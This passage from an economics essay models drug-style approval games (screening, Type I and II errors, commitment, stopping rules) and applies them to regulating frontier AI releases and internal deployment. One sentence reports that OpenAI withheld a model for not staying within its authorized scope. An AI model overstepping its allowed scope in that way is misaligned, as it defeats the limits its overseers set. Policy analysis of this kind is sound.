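We can check these figures with a low type that has just passed. If it applies, it has a 73.6% chance of approval for a product worth 0.286 and pays 0.15, so it expects about 0.060. If it tests again, it has a 2 in 7 chance of a second pass, which brings certain approval for a product now worth 0.375. It therefore expects 2/7 × (0.375 − 0.15) − 0.004, which is also about 0.060. A high type expects 0.165 from applying and 0.146 from testing again, so it applies.

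The regulator is also indifferent between approving and rejecting. When low types apply 61% of the time, 45% of the applications after one pass come from high types and 55% from low types. Their average quality is 0.45 × 0.429 + 0.55 × 0.286 = 0.35, which equals the bar for approval.

After a first failure, a high type always tests again. A low type withdraws with probability 0.90 and tests again with probability 0.10. If a firm fails and then passes, it applies, and the regulator refuses with probability

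1 − ((n + 2)/m) × [((n + 1)/(m − 1)) × ce + cs] = 1 − 4 × (0.028 + 0.15) = 0.29.

This refusal rate makes a low type that has failed once indifferent between withdrawing and testing again. It has a 1 in 7 chance of passing the next test, so each pass costs it an average of 7 × 0.004 = 0.028 in testing, plus 0.15 to apply. The total, 0.178, is 71.2% of the 0.25 that its product would then be worth, so its expected gain is zero if the regulator approves 71.2% of these applications. Because most low types have left, 80% of these applications come from high types, and their average quality is again 0.35.

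The order of the results matters. If a firm passes, tests again and fails, the regulator always refuses it, even though it has the same number of passes and failures as a firm that failed first and then passed. A high type would have applied after the first pass, so the regulator infers from the second test that the firm is a low type.

High types can therefore spend less on testing than low types. Among firms that pass the first test, every high type stops there, while 39% of low types pay for a second test. This reverses ordinary signalling, in which the better firm spends more to set itself apart. After a failure the usual pattern returns, because high types continue testing and most low types give up. Over the whole game in this example, high types run an average of 1.67 tests and low types 1.15.

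### The late-submission equilibrium

The early equilibrium exists, when the average product with one pass is below the bar, only if applying is much dearer than testing:

cs − ce > m(m + 1) / [(n + 1)(n + 2)].

In the example, the left side is 0.146 and the right side is 0.107. Cheap testing encourages early applications because it gives a low type with a first pass an attractive alternative to applying. The regulator can then refuse fewer applications without drawing in more low types, so high types find it worth applying at once.

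A late-submission equilibrium also exists whenever the average product with one pass is below the bar, so the example has both equilibria. In the late one, the regulator refuses everyone who applies after one test, and every firm that passes the first test takes a second. The regulator approves firms that pass both. If a firm fails the second test, a high type still applies, a low type applies 10% of the time, and the regulator refuses 40% of these applications. Firms that fail the first test behave as they do in the early equilibrium.

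The table compares the two using 945 hypothetical products, a number chosen so that the counts of firms are whole numbers. High types own 189 and low types own 756. The decisions shown are averages, rounded to whole products.

| Out of 945 products | Early submission | Late submission |
|---|---|---|
| Firm withdraws | 746 | 792 |
| Firm applies | 199 | 153 |
| Regulator refuses | 50 | 31 |
| Regulator approves | 149 | 122 |
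| Approved with expected quality below the bar | 63 | 12 |
| Refused with expected quality above the bar | 27 | 25 |

In the early equilibrium, firms withdraw about fifteen products for every one the regulator refuses. More than half of the refused products come from high types and deserved approval.

Approved products often only just meet the bar. In the early equilibrium, 135 of the 149 approvals come from groups of applications with an average quality of exactly 0.35. The other 14 are products from low types that passed twice, and their average is 0.375. The regulator can keep out the worst products, but not the ones just below the bar. Average quality rises clearly above the bar only when high types are common or when low types withdraw early.

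With these numbers, the late equilibrium is better for the regulator and for high types, and no worse for low types. The regulator gains about fourteen times as much in the late equilibrium, counting products that pass twice, which are strictly above the bar. Carpenter and Ting's draft leaves those products out and so puts the regulator's gain at zero in both equilibria. Patients might still prefer the early equilibrium, because in the late one 63 good products that were ready after one test must wait for a second, and the game's payoffs don't account for delay. The draft selects the early equilibrium wherever it exists, and the published article does not choose between the two.

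### How costs change the errors

A Type I error in this game is approving a product whose expected quality, given the firm's type, is below k. In the early equilibrium, the regulator approves 73.6% of applications after one pass, and 55% of those come from low types, so the error rate is 0.736 × 0.55 = 0.40 per application. After a failure followed by a pass, it is 0.712 × 0.20 = 0.14. The Type II error rates, for refusing high types, are 0.12 and 0.23 respectively.

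If the regulator knew each firm's type and could run the tests itself, it would make neither error. The errors arise because the two types apply together and the regulator cannot tell them apart.

A higher cost of applying increases Type I errors. If cs rises from 0.15 to 0.20, the error rate after one pass goes from 40% to 47%. The share of low types among applicants doesn't change, because it has to be the share that brings average quality to k. But when applying costs more, a lower refusal rate is enough to keep low types from applying more often, so the regulator approves more of the same mixed group. Under Tetenov's fixed rule, a higher cost keeps weak firms out instead.

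In the example, once applying costs about 0.222, a low type that fails its first test always withdraws. The regulator then knows that any firm that fails and later passes is a high type, and approves it. The error rate for these applications climbs from 14% to 20% as the cost rises towards that point, then drops to zero. Carpenter and Ting conclude in their draft that a regulator would like testing and applying to be costly enough for this to happen.

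The effect of testing costs depends on how long development has lasted. If a test costs 0.002 instead of 0.004, the error rate after one pass rises slightly, from 40.5% to 40.9%, and the error rate after a failure and a pass falls from 14.2% to 13.1%. A low type that has passed once can test again instead of applying. When testing costs less, the regulator needs fewer refusals to keep that type from applying, so it approves more applications and makes more Type I errors. A low type that has failed once must test again to stay in the game. Lower testing costs make continuing more attractive, so the regulator must refuse more often.

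Large, experienced firms probably pay less per test. Carpenter and Ting therefore predict that the regulator will approve more bad products (Type I errors) from large firms after short development and from small firms after long development. Rejections of good products (Type II errors) should follow the opposite pattern. Carpenter and Ting tested the Type I prediction on FDA approvals and found support for parts of it.

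These results also imply unexpected preferences for interest groups. A consumer group that mainly fears bad products should want a higher bar and a lower cost of applying, while a patient group that mainly fears delay and refusal should want the opposite on both.

The costs in the example are large compared with the prize. Applying costs 0.15, more than half of the 0.286 that a low type with one pass could earn. In their draft, Carpenter and Ting conceded that the FDA's application fee, $573,500 in fiscal year 2004, might be too small beside a drug's revenue to affect either side's strategy. In the previous section's illustration, a frontier developer's evaluations cost 0.2% of its prize. If both testing and applying were that cheap, the early equilibrium would disappear. In the late one, the regulator would refuse nearly every product with one pass and one failure and approve little except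 products that passed twice. Type I errors would almost vanish, but so would most approvals of high types with mixed records. Cheap testing lets in weak products under a fixed pass mark, but in this game, where the regulator adjusts, it mostly keeps out good ones.

### New versions and repeat applications

Carpenter and Ting assume that both sides see every test result, but a developer that runs its own evaluations could easily withhold results from the regulator. They also assume that the firm has one product and applies once, that withdrawal is worth nothing, and that there are no rivals. These last assumptions are reasonable simplifications for a single drug, but each is doubtful for a frontier AI model.

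A drug's molecule stays the same from its first trial to its last sale, but AI developers release families of related models and replace them quickly. OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra, its most capable public model at the time, in early September 2026. Later that month it added two cheaper models, which OpenAI says it trained with similar methods (*Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna*). OpenAI lists GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September and GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October. GPT-6.2 versions of Astra and Sol followed in mid-November. A regulator would have had to decide whether these were seven products or a few products with several versions.

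Random refusal works only if a refusal is final. Suppose a refused firm in the early equilibrium may relabel its product as a new version, pay 0.15 again and get a fresh decision. A low type with one pass would then expect 0.082 from applying instead of 0.060, so every low type would apply. To restore the balance, the regulator would have to refuse 33% of applications instead of 26%. Even then, every low type that applied would eventually get approval, after 1.5 applications on average, so refusals would act as an extra fee and no longer keep any product off the market.

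The regulator could require new test results with each new version and also count the results from earlier versions. A test on a closely related model is like an increase in n in the Beta distribution, and the gap between the two types, 1/n, shrinks as n grows. A developer with a long public record would therefore have less private information to exploit. This works only if the new version resembles the old one in the respects that matter for safety, and the developer knows more about that than the regulator does.

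Approval also covers only the tested version. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, describe a system that a company assesses in January and then fine-tunes every day through February. By March it may be much more capable, though no single change was large enough to require a new report. They are writing about systems that companies use in-house, where no customer demands a stable version. Products on sale change in more discrete steps, which gives a regulator more natural points to ask for tests.

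### What an unreleased model is worth

Carpenter and Ting's firm gets nothing after it withdraws. This is nearly true of a drug company, which cannot sell an unapproved molecule and has little other use for it. But an AI developer can use an unreleased model immediately. Kwon and Casper call this internal deployment, and point out that companies use their models to write code and run AI research, often with fewer safeguards than the public versions have. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, notes that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before its release, and that Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 internally before releasing them. Some models may never be released. *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), a November article in the Brazilian business magazine Exame based on reporting by Axios, described employees of OpenAI and Anthropic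 discussing whether to keep future frontier models inside the laboratories. Neither company had announced such a policy.

How internal use changes the game depends on how it relates to release. Let w be the value to the developer of using its AI model internally. If the developer gets w whether or not it releases the AI model, the game doesn't change, because w adds the same amount to the developer's payoffs from approval, refusal and withdrawal. A large internal value is therefore not, by itself, an objection to the Carpenter-Ting model.

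The results change if a model is worth more to its developer while nobody else has it. Suppose that in the example this exclusive use is worth 0.1 and ends on release. Approval is then worth 0.1 less to every firm, which hurts low types most because their products earn less. After one pass, the regulator needs to refuse only 2% of applications to keep low types applying at the same rate, compared with 26% in the original game. A low type that fails its first test withdraws at once. Screening therefore works better for releases, but developers still use their unreleased weak models internally. If exclusive use were worth more than 0.35, even a high type with two passes would keep its model to itself, and the regulator would receive no applications.

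The outcome also depends on whether a refusal ends internal use. Suppose a firm keeps w if it withdraws but loses it if the regulator refuses its application. Applying then puts 0.1 at risk, so low types are more cautious, and the regulator can keep them indifferent between applying and withdrawing by refusing 20% of applications. Such a rule would give weak developers a reason to withdraw quietly, because they could keep using an unsubmitted model internally.

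Most of the rules that Kwon and Casper examined would leave internal use alone or only require reports on it. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in the US Senate in 2025, would forbid deployment without compliance, but it defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the developer's custody. California and New York require large developers to send regulators quarterly summaries of the risks of internal use. Pistillo considers it an open question whether the EU's AI Act covers internal deployment. A veto that applies only to release would leave a developer free to choose w.

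Developers also have options between full release and no release. In November 2026, CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported that OpenAI had released a model built to find and exploit security flaws, but only to a small group of vetted customers. Limited release would be a fourth outcome in the game, with less profit than approval and less exposure to harm. A firm that can fall back on limited release loses less when the regulator refuses a general release, so a given refusal rate deters the firm less.

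A developer may also replace a withdrawn model with a successor. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in late September because it was not good enough at staying within its authorized scope, and released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months later. OpenAI made this decision without a regulator, so it is weak evidence of how a veto would work. But it shows that a developer can withdraw a model and lose weeks of sales rather than the whole project. This makes withdrawal an easier choice than it is in the game, whether the developer's model is sound or weak.

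### Rivals

Carpenter and Ting say the theory could include other actors, such as competing firms, but warn that adding them would make the analysis hard to keep clear. In their draft, they promised a game with two firms as the next step.

Suppose a second test gives a competitor time to launch first, which reduces the firm's earnings by a tenth. A low type with one pass then has a stronger incentive to apply at once, so the regulator must refuse 30% of such applications instead of 26%. A low type with one failure has a weaker incentive to keep testing, so the regulator can refuse 21% of applications after a later pass instead of 29%. Competition therefore acts like a higher testing cost. It lowers the Type I error rate among early applications and raises it among late ones, provided that the regulator adjusts its refusals. If the regulator still refused only 26% of early applications, every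 low type with one pass would apply.

Competition can also change what a refusal achieves. Suppose that all users who cannot get one developer's model turn to a rival's model of quality r. Refusing then gives the regulator r − k instead of zero, so it should approve any model whose expected quality is above r. If the rival also had to pass the regulator's review, r is probably close to k, and little changes. If the rival sells from a country where the regulator has no power, r may be well below k, lowering the bar for approval. With r at 0.30 in the example, the regulator would accept the average product with one pass, whose quality is 0.333. If only some users switch, the bar falls by less.

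Competition between developers might instead raise standards if the regulator rewards safety. *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) models several developers, each with its own private value for release, facing one regulator that clears only models above a compliance threshold. As in Carpenter and Ting's game, a developer cannot recover what it spends on compliance, whether or not its model is cleared. The auction is meant to push developers beyond the threshold, since capabilities are growing so fast that a minimum set today may soon be too low. In Carpenter and Ting's game, a firm with two passes is certain of approval and has no reason to do more.

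Whether competition helps or harms depends largely on what wins customers. Days before Anthropic's stock-market debut, OpenAI presented GPT-6.2 Astra as better than Anthropic's strongest Fable model on a test of professional work, and much cheaper. Competing on capability and price favours early release. But OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra during the same contest, so pressure from a rival did not prevent that withdrawal.

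## Who decides when testing stops, and what commitment by the regulator changes

In Carpenter and Ting's game, a firm runs at most two tests. In practice a firm can always run another trial, so someone has to decide when the evidence is good enough to approve the product or bad enough to abandon it. Whoever pays for the evidence wants to stop sooner than someone who gets it free. The result depends on who controls the decision and whether the regulator can commit in advance.

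### Wald's problem

The statistician Abraham Wald solved the simplest version of this problem in the 1940s, with one decision-maker, the planner, who both pays for the evidence and acts on it. A product is either good or bad, and the planner starts with a 50% belief that it is good. Each test result raises or lowers that belief, and the planner can then approve the product, abandon it or pay for more evidence.

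In Wald's solution, the planner approves the product when the belief reaches an upper limit, abandons it when the belief reaches a lower limit, and keeps testing in between. At the upper limit, more evidence would probably confirm the decision, and the chance of discovering a mistake is too small to justify the cost and delay. The two limits are closer together when testing is more expensive.

The limits depend on costs and stakes, but not on the starting belief or on how long testing has lasted. If the upper limit is 75%, a quarter of approved products are bad, whether approval took a month or five years. The limits also determine how often the planner approves. Tests move the belief up or down but do not change it on average, so with limits of 16% and 75% the chance of reaching the upper one first is

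(50 − 16) / (75 − 16) = 58%.

### A regulator that learns by waiting

*Protection without Capture* (Carpenter, 2004) applies this kind of stopping problem to a regulator that does not pay for the tests but is worse off when it delays. The regulator sees noisy results on whether a drug harms each patient, so it learns the drug's true danger only gradually. Approval is hard to reverse, and a dangerous drug would damage the regulator's reputation for protecting the public. Waiting brings more information, but patients and the firm press for a decision. The regulator should therefore approve only when the drug's expected benefit exceeds its expected harm by more than the value of what it would still learn by waiting.

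Carpenter built a model in which producers have no political influence, and found that established firms still do better. He used it to question an argument economists had made since George Stigler, that when a regulation favours large, established firms, those firms have probably captured the regulator, meaning they have bent it to their own interests.

One reason is the regulator's familiarity with the firm. Suppose approving either of two drugs would bring the public an expected net benefit of 1. The first comes from a firm the regulator knows well, and its true net benefit is equally likely to be 0 or 2. The second comes from a newcomer, and its true net benefit is equally likely to be −4 or 6. If the regulator waits, it learns the true benefit and approves the drug only if that benefit is positive, but it counts the political pressure from waiting as a loss of 0.5. For the familiar firm's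 drug, waiting is worth 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 = 0.5, which is less than 1, so the regulator approves at once. For the newcomer's, waiting is worth 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 = 2.5, so it waits. It does so because it has more to learn about the newcomer, even though the regulator in this example does not dislike risk.

The familiar firm keeps its advantage even with a poor reputation. If its drug were worth either −0.2 or 1.8, the expected benefit would be 0.8, less than the newcomer's, and the regulator would still approve it first. Carpenter found that firms with many applications can expect faster approval and a better chance of it, even when their safety record is below the industry average.

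The first drug for a disease also gets a shorter review than later ones, even when the later ones are known to be better, because patients with no treatment press hardest for approval. Large firms often enter a market early, and they can bear delay more easily than a start-up with one product.

Carpenter notes that capture could add to these advantages, but his result implies that quick approvals for large firms are weak evidence of it. A regulator of frontier AI would probably decide faster on a developer whose earlier models it had examined than on a new developer, even without favouritism. Carpenter's basic model takes the flow of applications as given, so it leaves out the firm's decision to stop testing.

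### When the firm pays and the regulator decides

*Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) splits Wald's planner into two players, a firm and a regulator. The firm pays for research for as long as it continues, and gains a fixed amount from approval whether the product is good or bad. The regulator pays nothing for research, gains from approving a good product and loses from approving a bad one. Both see every result as it arrives, and both prefer earlier payoffs. The firm can always stop testing, so it controls the lower limit. Who sets the upper limit depends on the rules, and the paper compares three sets of them.

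When the firm has authority, it may apply for approval only once, and the regulator must accept or refuse on the evidence so far, without demanding more tests. When no one commits, the regulator can respond to any application by waiting for more research. When the regulator commits, it announces the standard of evidence for approval before testing starts and keeps to it. Henry and Ottaviani link these three arrangements to the history of American drug regulation. The firm had authority in the early twentieth century, the regulator gained the power to ask for more data after 1938, and the 1962 amendments let it set standards in advance.

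In one of Henry and Ottaviani's numerical cases, the regulator gains 4 from approving a good product and loses 6 from approving a bad one. Its cutoff for an immediate decision is therefore a 6 / (4 + 6) = 60% chance that the product is good. The firm gains 1.5 from approval and pays 3 per unit of time for research. The planner counts the gains and costs of both. The limits below come from the conditions in the paper's appendix. The table follows 1,000 products that each start with a 50% chance of being good. Product counts are rounded to the nearest ten, and the last column gives the average gain per product to the firm and the regulator together.

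| Arrangement | Firm or planner gives up at | Approval at | Products approved | Bad ones approved | Good ones abandoned | Combined gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wald's planner | 16% | 75% | 580 | 150 | 70 | 1.12 |
| Firm has authority | 17% | 60% | 770 | 310 | 40 | 0.94 |
| Regulator commits | 30% | 80% | 400 | 80 | 180 | 0.97 |
| No one commits | 43% | 90% | 150 | 10 | 360 | 0.43 |

When the firm has authority, it applies as soon as the belief reaches 60%, because it gains nothing from further evidence. The regulator is then indifferent, so its average gain is zero and the firm receives the whole 0.94. If research were free and nobody minded delay, the firm would do even better by testing until the belief was either 60% or zero. It would get 0.5 / 0.6 = 83% of products approved, including every good one and about 330 bad ones per 1,000 products. This matches a well-known result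 in the theory of persuasion by Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow. They assumed that the persuader could commit to a test design in advance, and Henry and Ottaviani show that a firm free to stop at any moment reaches the same outcome.

### Why a regulator that cannot commit gets too little research

When the regulator believes a product is 60% likely to be good, approving it has an expected value of zero. The regulator loses nothing by waiting, so it asks for more evidence, which might be useful. As the belief rises, delaying a product that is probably good does more harm, and in the example the regulator stops asking at 90%. The firm knows it must pay for research until the belief reaches 90%, so it gives up at 43%, when the product is still nearly as likely to be good as bad. The regulator therefore gets very strong evidence about the few products that reach 90% and little about the rest.

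The regulator can do better by committing to a bar of 80%. If the firm still gave up at 43%, the lower bar would reduce the regulator's average gain from 0.40 to 0.37. But because the firm now has a better chance of approval, it continues until the belief falls to 30%, which raises the regulator's gain to 0.73 and the firm's from 0.03 to 0.24. Henry and Ottaviani prove that both sides are always at least as well off when the regulator commits as when no one does. This is because the regulator's original bar was already the best one given the firm's behaviour, so lowering it slightly barely reduces the regulator's gain, while even a little extra persistence by the firm increases that gain by more.

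In this model, a regulator uses commitment to promise leniency. If it committed to a 95% bar instead, a firm would give up at about 55%. The firm would therefore never start testing a product that began at 50%, and the regulator would receive no evidence.

The regulator should commit to a lower approval threshold when the product looks less promising at the start. In the example, it should commit to 74% for a product that starts at 36%, and to 82% for one that starts at 55%. The lower threshold encourages a firm with a doubtful product to test, which a firm with a good product would do anyway. But once the belief reaches 80%, the research is already paid for, and the regulator would prefer to hold out for 90%. If firms expect it to do that, the commitment has no effect and they give up at 43% again.

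In Tetenov's model, commitment deters firms that know their products are bad. In Henry and Ottaviani's model, the firm and the regulator start with the same belief about the product, so the regulator needs commitment only to get enough research from a firm that pays for all of it.

### When testing is expensive

Now let research cost 15 per unit of time, a figure that Henry and Ottaviani also use, and leave everything else unchanged.

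| Arrangement | Firm or planner gives up at | Approval at | Firm's gain | Regulator's gain | Combined gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wald's planner | 35% | 55% | – | – | 0.56 |
| Firm has authority | 36% | 60% | 0.52 | 0 | 0.52 |
| Regulator commits | 43% | 67% | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| No one commits | 58% | 80% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without commitment, the firm would give up at a belief of 58%, which is above the starting belief, so it does no research. If the regulator commits, the firm does research but stops at 43%, whereas the planner would continue to 35%. In this case, leaving the choice to the firm comes closest to the planner's solution at both limits.

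High research costs favour the firm's authority for two reasons. The firm always gives up too early, because it ignores what the regulator would gain from more evidence, and a higher bar makes it give up earlier still. The regulator also sets its bar without counting the cost of research or the firm's profit. As research gets more expensive, the planner accepts weaker evidence, and the planner's upper limit eventually falls below the regulator's cutoff of 60%. In this example that happens at a cost of about 10, beyond which the firm's authority produces fewer mistakes of both kinds than commitment does, measured against the planner's choice. The firm's authority becomes the better arrangement at a somewhat lower cost, and commitment was only slightly better at a cost of 3.

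This ranking gives a dollar of the firm's profit the same weight as a dollar of public benefit. A regulator that cared only about the public would always prefer commitment. In the second table, it gets 0.21 if it commits and nothing if the firm has authority. Henry and Ottaviani also consider the case in which the firm's gain is a price that patients pay. The price is a transfer, so it does not change the planner's solution. Giving the firm authority is then better than commitment by the regulator only if the price is high enough.

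A regulator that counts the firm's research costs as well as the public's benefit may want to be strict. If the price is high, the firm has too much reason to test, and may spend heavily on products with little chance of success. The regulator should then commit to a higher bar than it would otherwise apply, or block research entirely when the starting belief is very low. Henry and Ottaviani compare blocking research to the FDA's power to put a proposed human trial on hold. Their example for the higher bar is cancer drugs, where more than a thousand trials of one type of treatment were competing for too few patients.

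For frontier AI, the direct cost of testing is probably too low to justify leaving the decision to the developer. The firm spends about a fifth of its prize on research on average, even at the lower research cost and with a committed regulator. In the earlier illustration, a frontier developer's evaluations cost only 0.2% of its prize, but a two-month review of the same model cost it a tenth of the prize. Henry and Ottaviani find that enough impatience also favours giving the firm authority, even when research is free. But they assume that the firm and the regulator lose value from delay at the same rate. If users can keep using the developer's previous model while they wait, the public loses less from a delay than the developer does, and the case for giving the developer authority is weaker.

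### Why the best rule depends on past results

Henry and Ottaviani's regulator announces one approval threshold and never changes it. McClellan (2022), in *Experimentation and Approval Mechanisms*, asks which rule a regulator would choose if it could commit to any, including one that depends on the whole record of results. The firm can still quit at any time, and neither side can pay the other.

When the firm is about to quit, the regulator can do better by lowering the bar than by keeping it fixed. In the example with cheap research, a firm facing a bar of 80% quits when the belief falls to 30%, and both then get nothing. If the regulator lowers the bar to 70% at that moment, the firm continues until the belief falls to 22%, and has about a 15% chance of reaching 70% first. An approval at 70% is worth 10 × 0.7 − 6 = 1 to the regulator on average, which is better than the nothing it gets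 if the project ends. Because the regulator lowers the bar only when the firm would otherwise quit, it loses nothing when the results go well.

McClellan proves that the best rule lowers the bar gradually instead of in a single step. The bar stays fixed until the belief falls to the point where the firm would quit. From then on, whenever the belief reaches a new low, the regulator lowers the bar just enough to keep the firm going. The bar never rises, even if the results improve. In the example, a regulator that opened at 80% would have lowered the bar to 75% by the time the belief fell to 26%, and to 72% when it fell to 24%. At 17% the bar would reach the regulator's cutoff of 60%, where approval is worth nothing to it, and the regulator would let the firm stop. The regulator needs only the current belief and the lowest belief so far from the record to apply the rule.

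The bar moves down, so approvals that take longer are more often mistakes. Of the products approved at 80%, 20% are bad, compared with 28% of those approved at 72% after a run of poor results. With Wald's planner, the share of bad products among those approved is the same however long testing takes, so if errors rise with the length of testing, that would suggest that the regulator depends on someone else to produce the evidence.

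McClellan thinks the FDA already does something similar when it lets a company run a second trial after a failed one and judges it by the same standard. In the example, raising the probability that a product is good from 50% to 80% multiplies its odds by four. If the probability instead falls to 30% and the regulator starts a new trial that again requires a fourfold increase in the odds, the product needs to reach only 63%. Judging the second trial by the same standard therefore lowers the standard for the product. McClellan also cites the FDA's decision in 2018 to relax its criteria for Alzheimer's drugs after many failures had discouraged companies from trying. This case fits less well, since the failures involved many different drugs and the model covers only one.

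McClellan shows that when both sides start with the same belief, there is an equilibrium in which the regulator achieves this result without commitment. Henry and Ottaviani get a much worse outcome without commitment partly because they consider only strategies that depend on the current belief, so the regulator cannot honour an earlier concession. A regulator might still end up in the worse equilibrium, however, because McClellan shows only that the better one exists.

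### When a fast track appears

The rule changes again if the firm has private information before testing begins. In McClellan's model, the firm receives a private signal that makes it either a high type or a low type, and the regulator can offer each type a different rule. The regulator would like to approve the high type's product sooner, but a low type would then claim to be high.

The solution can be a fast track, in which a firm that claims to be the high type starts with a low approval bar and a failure limit. If its results fall to that limit, the regulator sharply raises the bar above its starting level instead of refusing the product. The regulator then lowers the bar gradually, as in the ordinary rule.

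This separates the types because a low type is more likely to hit the failure limit. Suppose a high type believes its product has a 70% chance of being good and a low type believes 40%. The fast track approves the product when the test results would raise a high type's belief to 80%, and ends when they would lower it to 50%. A high type expects to fall out 33% of the time, and a low type that enters expects to fall out 43% of the time, since the same run of bad results is more likely if the product is bad. The threat of a higher bar therefore deters the low type more, so the regulator can lower the initial bar without attracting low types.

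A fast track is not always best. The regulator may have to lower the bar for the low type to keep it testing, and in some cases the high type faces the higher bar throughout. McClellan shows that the high type starts with a bar at least as low as the low type's if the regulator would be willing to approve even the low type's product without further tests. The main result assumes that research costs the regulator nothing, and McClellan proves it in full for a very confident high type.

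Two FDA programmes, Fast Track (since 1988) and Accelerated Approval (since 1992), require less evidence at the start, but a drug can lose its place if later trials disappoint. McClellan argues that this threat of removal lets the FDA ask for less evidence at first, and suggests extending such programmes beyond serious diseases. A fast track for frontier models would need the same threat. A developer that claimed its model was low-risk could have a short review, but if an early result was bad, it would have to face a stricter review than if it had made no claim.

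Private information also changes two conclusions from the simpler version. Higher research costs always hurt the regulator when both sides share the same belief, but may help it when the firm knows more, because they screen out low types, as in Tetenov's model. The regulator must also be able to commit to its promises. To keep a low type from lying, it may have to promise to approve that type's product at a belief below its own cutoff, even though it would rather refuse when the time came.

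McClellan considers commitment reasonable for the FDA, which handles so many drugs that breaking one promise would make companies distrust the next. A regulator of frontier AI would deal with only a few developers, but each releases models often, so a developer that saw the regulator break a promise would soon have a chance to respond.

All three models assume that the regulator sees the evidence, and more recent papers examine this assumption. In *Best Garbling is No Garbling*, Urgun and Whitmeyer (2025) study persuasion in real time and conclude that it is best not to add noise to evidence before the other side sees it. If the same is true of a firm's product tests, the open flow of results in Henry and Ottaviani's model is more realistic than it looks. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026) study a sender who can disclose selectively, which is closer to the position of a developer that runs its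 own evaluations.

### A review of fixed length

In each of these models, testing ends when the evidence reaches a threshold. Laws usually specify a number of days instead, as the American drug laws of 1938 and 1962 did and some American AI proposals would. A regulator with a fixed 30-day review stops at day 30 whether the evidence is overwhelming or almost balanced.

Fixing the length of a review wastes time on clear cases and leaves too little for close ones. In the example with cheap research and a committed regulator, 65% of good products and 16% of bad ones get approval. Suppose reaching a decision takes 30 days on average, with some products finishing in a week and others taking months. If evidence arrives at a steady rate, a review of fixed length would need 51 days to match those approval rates. A fixed 30-day review that passed 16% of bad products would pass only 52% of good ones.

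A deadline also has the advantage of preventing the regulator from asking for more and more research. A regulator that must decide on day 30 approves if the belief is above 60%, even if it would rather wait for 90%. This is close to the arrangement in which the firm has authority, except that the law sets when testing stops. The advantage disappears if the firm can file again the day after a refusal, because the regulator can then use refusals to demand more evidence, as in the arrangement where no one commits. Under deemed approval, a regulator that misses the deadline also loses its veto.

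Deadlines also affect the firm's effort. McClellan notes that if the regulator waits until a fixed date and approves only when the evidence is above a set level, the firm becomes quicker to quit after bad results as the date approaches. Suppose approval requires an 80% probability that the product is good, and that probability has fallen to 35%. The odds must increase more than sevenfold to reach the threshold, so the firm may reasonably keep testing with 25 days left but give up with five. The regulator then loses the late research that a gradually falling threshold would have produced.

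The effect of the 30-day period depends largely on whether it covers the testing or only the regulator's review of the results. If a developer tests before it files, it can test for as long as it likes, and the period limits only the time for review. If the regulator or an outside evaluator can start only when the developer hands over the finished model, both testing and review have to fit within the 30 days. Carpenter's model suggests that the period may then be longer than necessary for a small update from a developer the regulator knows well, and too short for a new developer's first model.

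A regulator could keep some of the benefits of both by announcing limits as well as a date. It would approve or refuse early if the belief reached a limit, and extend the review once if the belief was still between the limits on day 30. McClellan's result implies that the approval bar for the extension should be lower than the original one, unless the developer had asked for a fast track. How far the regulator can lower the bar depends on the stakes. With the payoffs in the example, it can go from 80% to 60%. If a bad release did 99 times as much harm as a good one did good, the regulator's cutoff would be 99%, and it could barely lower the bar for a discouraged developer. If the regulator could withdraw a model after release, a mistaken approval would do less harm, so it could lower the bar further.

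## What drug-approval records show about screening and errors

Drug records can partly test the Carpenter-Ting game. The game predicts that firms withdraw most weak products before the regulator sees them, and that the regulator's mistakes depend on how much testing costs the firm and how long the firm has been testing. The second prediction is easier to check because approved drugs have a public history, while abandoned drugs leave few public records.

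### How many drugs reach the FDA

Carpenter and Ting assembled a database of 32,216 compounds that firms had developed under the American system over about 30 years. Firms had never tested 15,282 of them on people. The database has reliable clinical records for 16,723 of the other 16,934. Firms submitted 2,789 of these (16.7%) to the FDA and had abandoned the rest or left them unresolved.

About five in six drugs that entered human trials therefore never reached the regulator. Carpenter cites a 1995 estimate by the General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress, that the FDA rejects 40% to 50% of new drug applications. If that rate applied to all 2,789 submissions, the agency rejected between 1,100 and 1,400 drugs. Firms had not submitted about 13,900 others, or 10 to 12 for every rejection. This ratio is rough because some of the 13,900 were still in development and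 the FDA may later approve a drug that it first rejected. The early-submission example had about 15 withdrawals per refusal, but the similarity means little because the example's costs and pass rates were not based on real drugs.

A rejection rate near one half also means that screening is far from complete. This fits the game, in which low types sometimes apply.

### Why firms abandon drugs

Firms abandon drugs for several reasons, so the number of abandoned drugs does not show that the veto caused firms to abandon them. Arrowsmith (2011), in *Phase II failures: 2008–2010*, counted the reasons companies gave for stopping drugs in mid-stage trials. Of the drugs with a stated reason, about half had not worked well enough, about a fifth had safety problems, and nearly 30% were stopped for "strategic reasons".

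It is hard to tell from these categories how much screening took place. A company that drops an ineffective drug does what the low type does in the game, but it might have dropped the drug anyway if doctors and insurers would not pay for it. "Strategic" could mean that the company privately thought approval unlikely, or that the market was too small. Some strategic abandonment has nothing to do with quality. Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021), in *Killer Acquisitions*, estimated that in 5.3% to 7.4% of the acquisitions in their sample, the buyer acquired a competing drug project to shut it down. The regulator receives no application in these cases either, although the drug may have been good.

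Comparing results across trial phases gives better evidence. *P-hacking in clinical trials and how incentives shape the distribution of results across phases* (Adda, Decker and Ottaviani, 2020) analyzes p-values that drug trials reported to ClinicalTrials.gov, the American public registry, and finds that a larger share were statistically significant in Phase III than in Phase II. One possible reason is that companies manipulate the later trials, when more money is at stake. Another is selective continuation, in which companies drop drugs that did badly in Phase II.

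Selective continuation can raise the pass rate substantially without any cheating. In the painkiller example, 48% of all drugs pass the first trial. If companies drop every drug that fails, 75% of the remaining drugs are good, and the pass rate in a second trial of the same kind is 72.5%.

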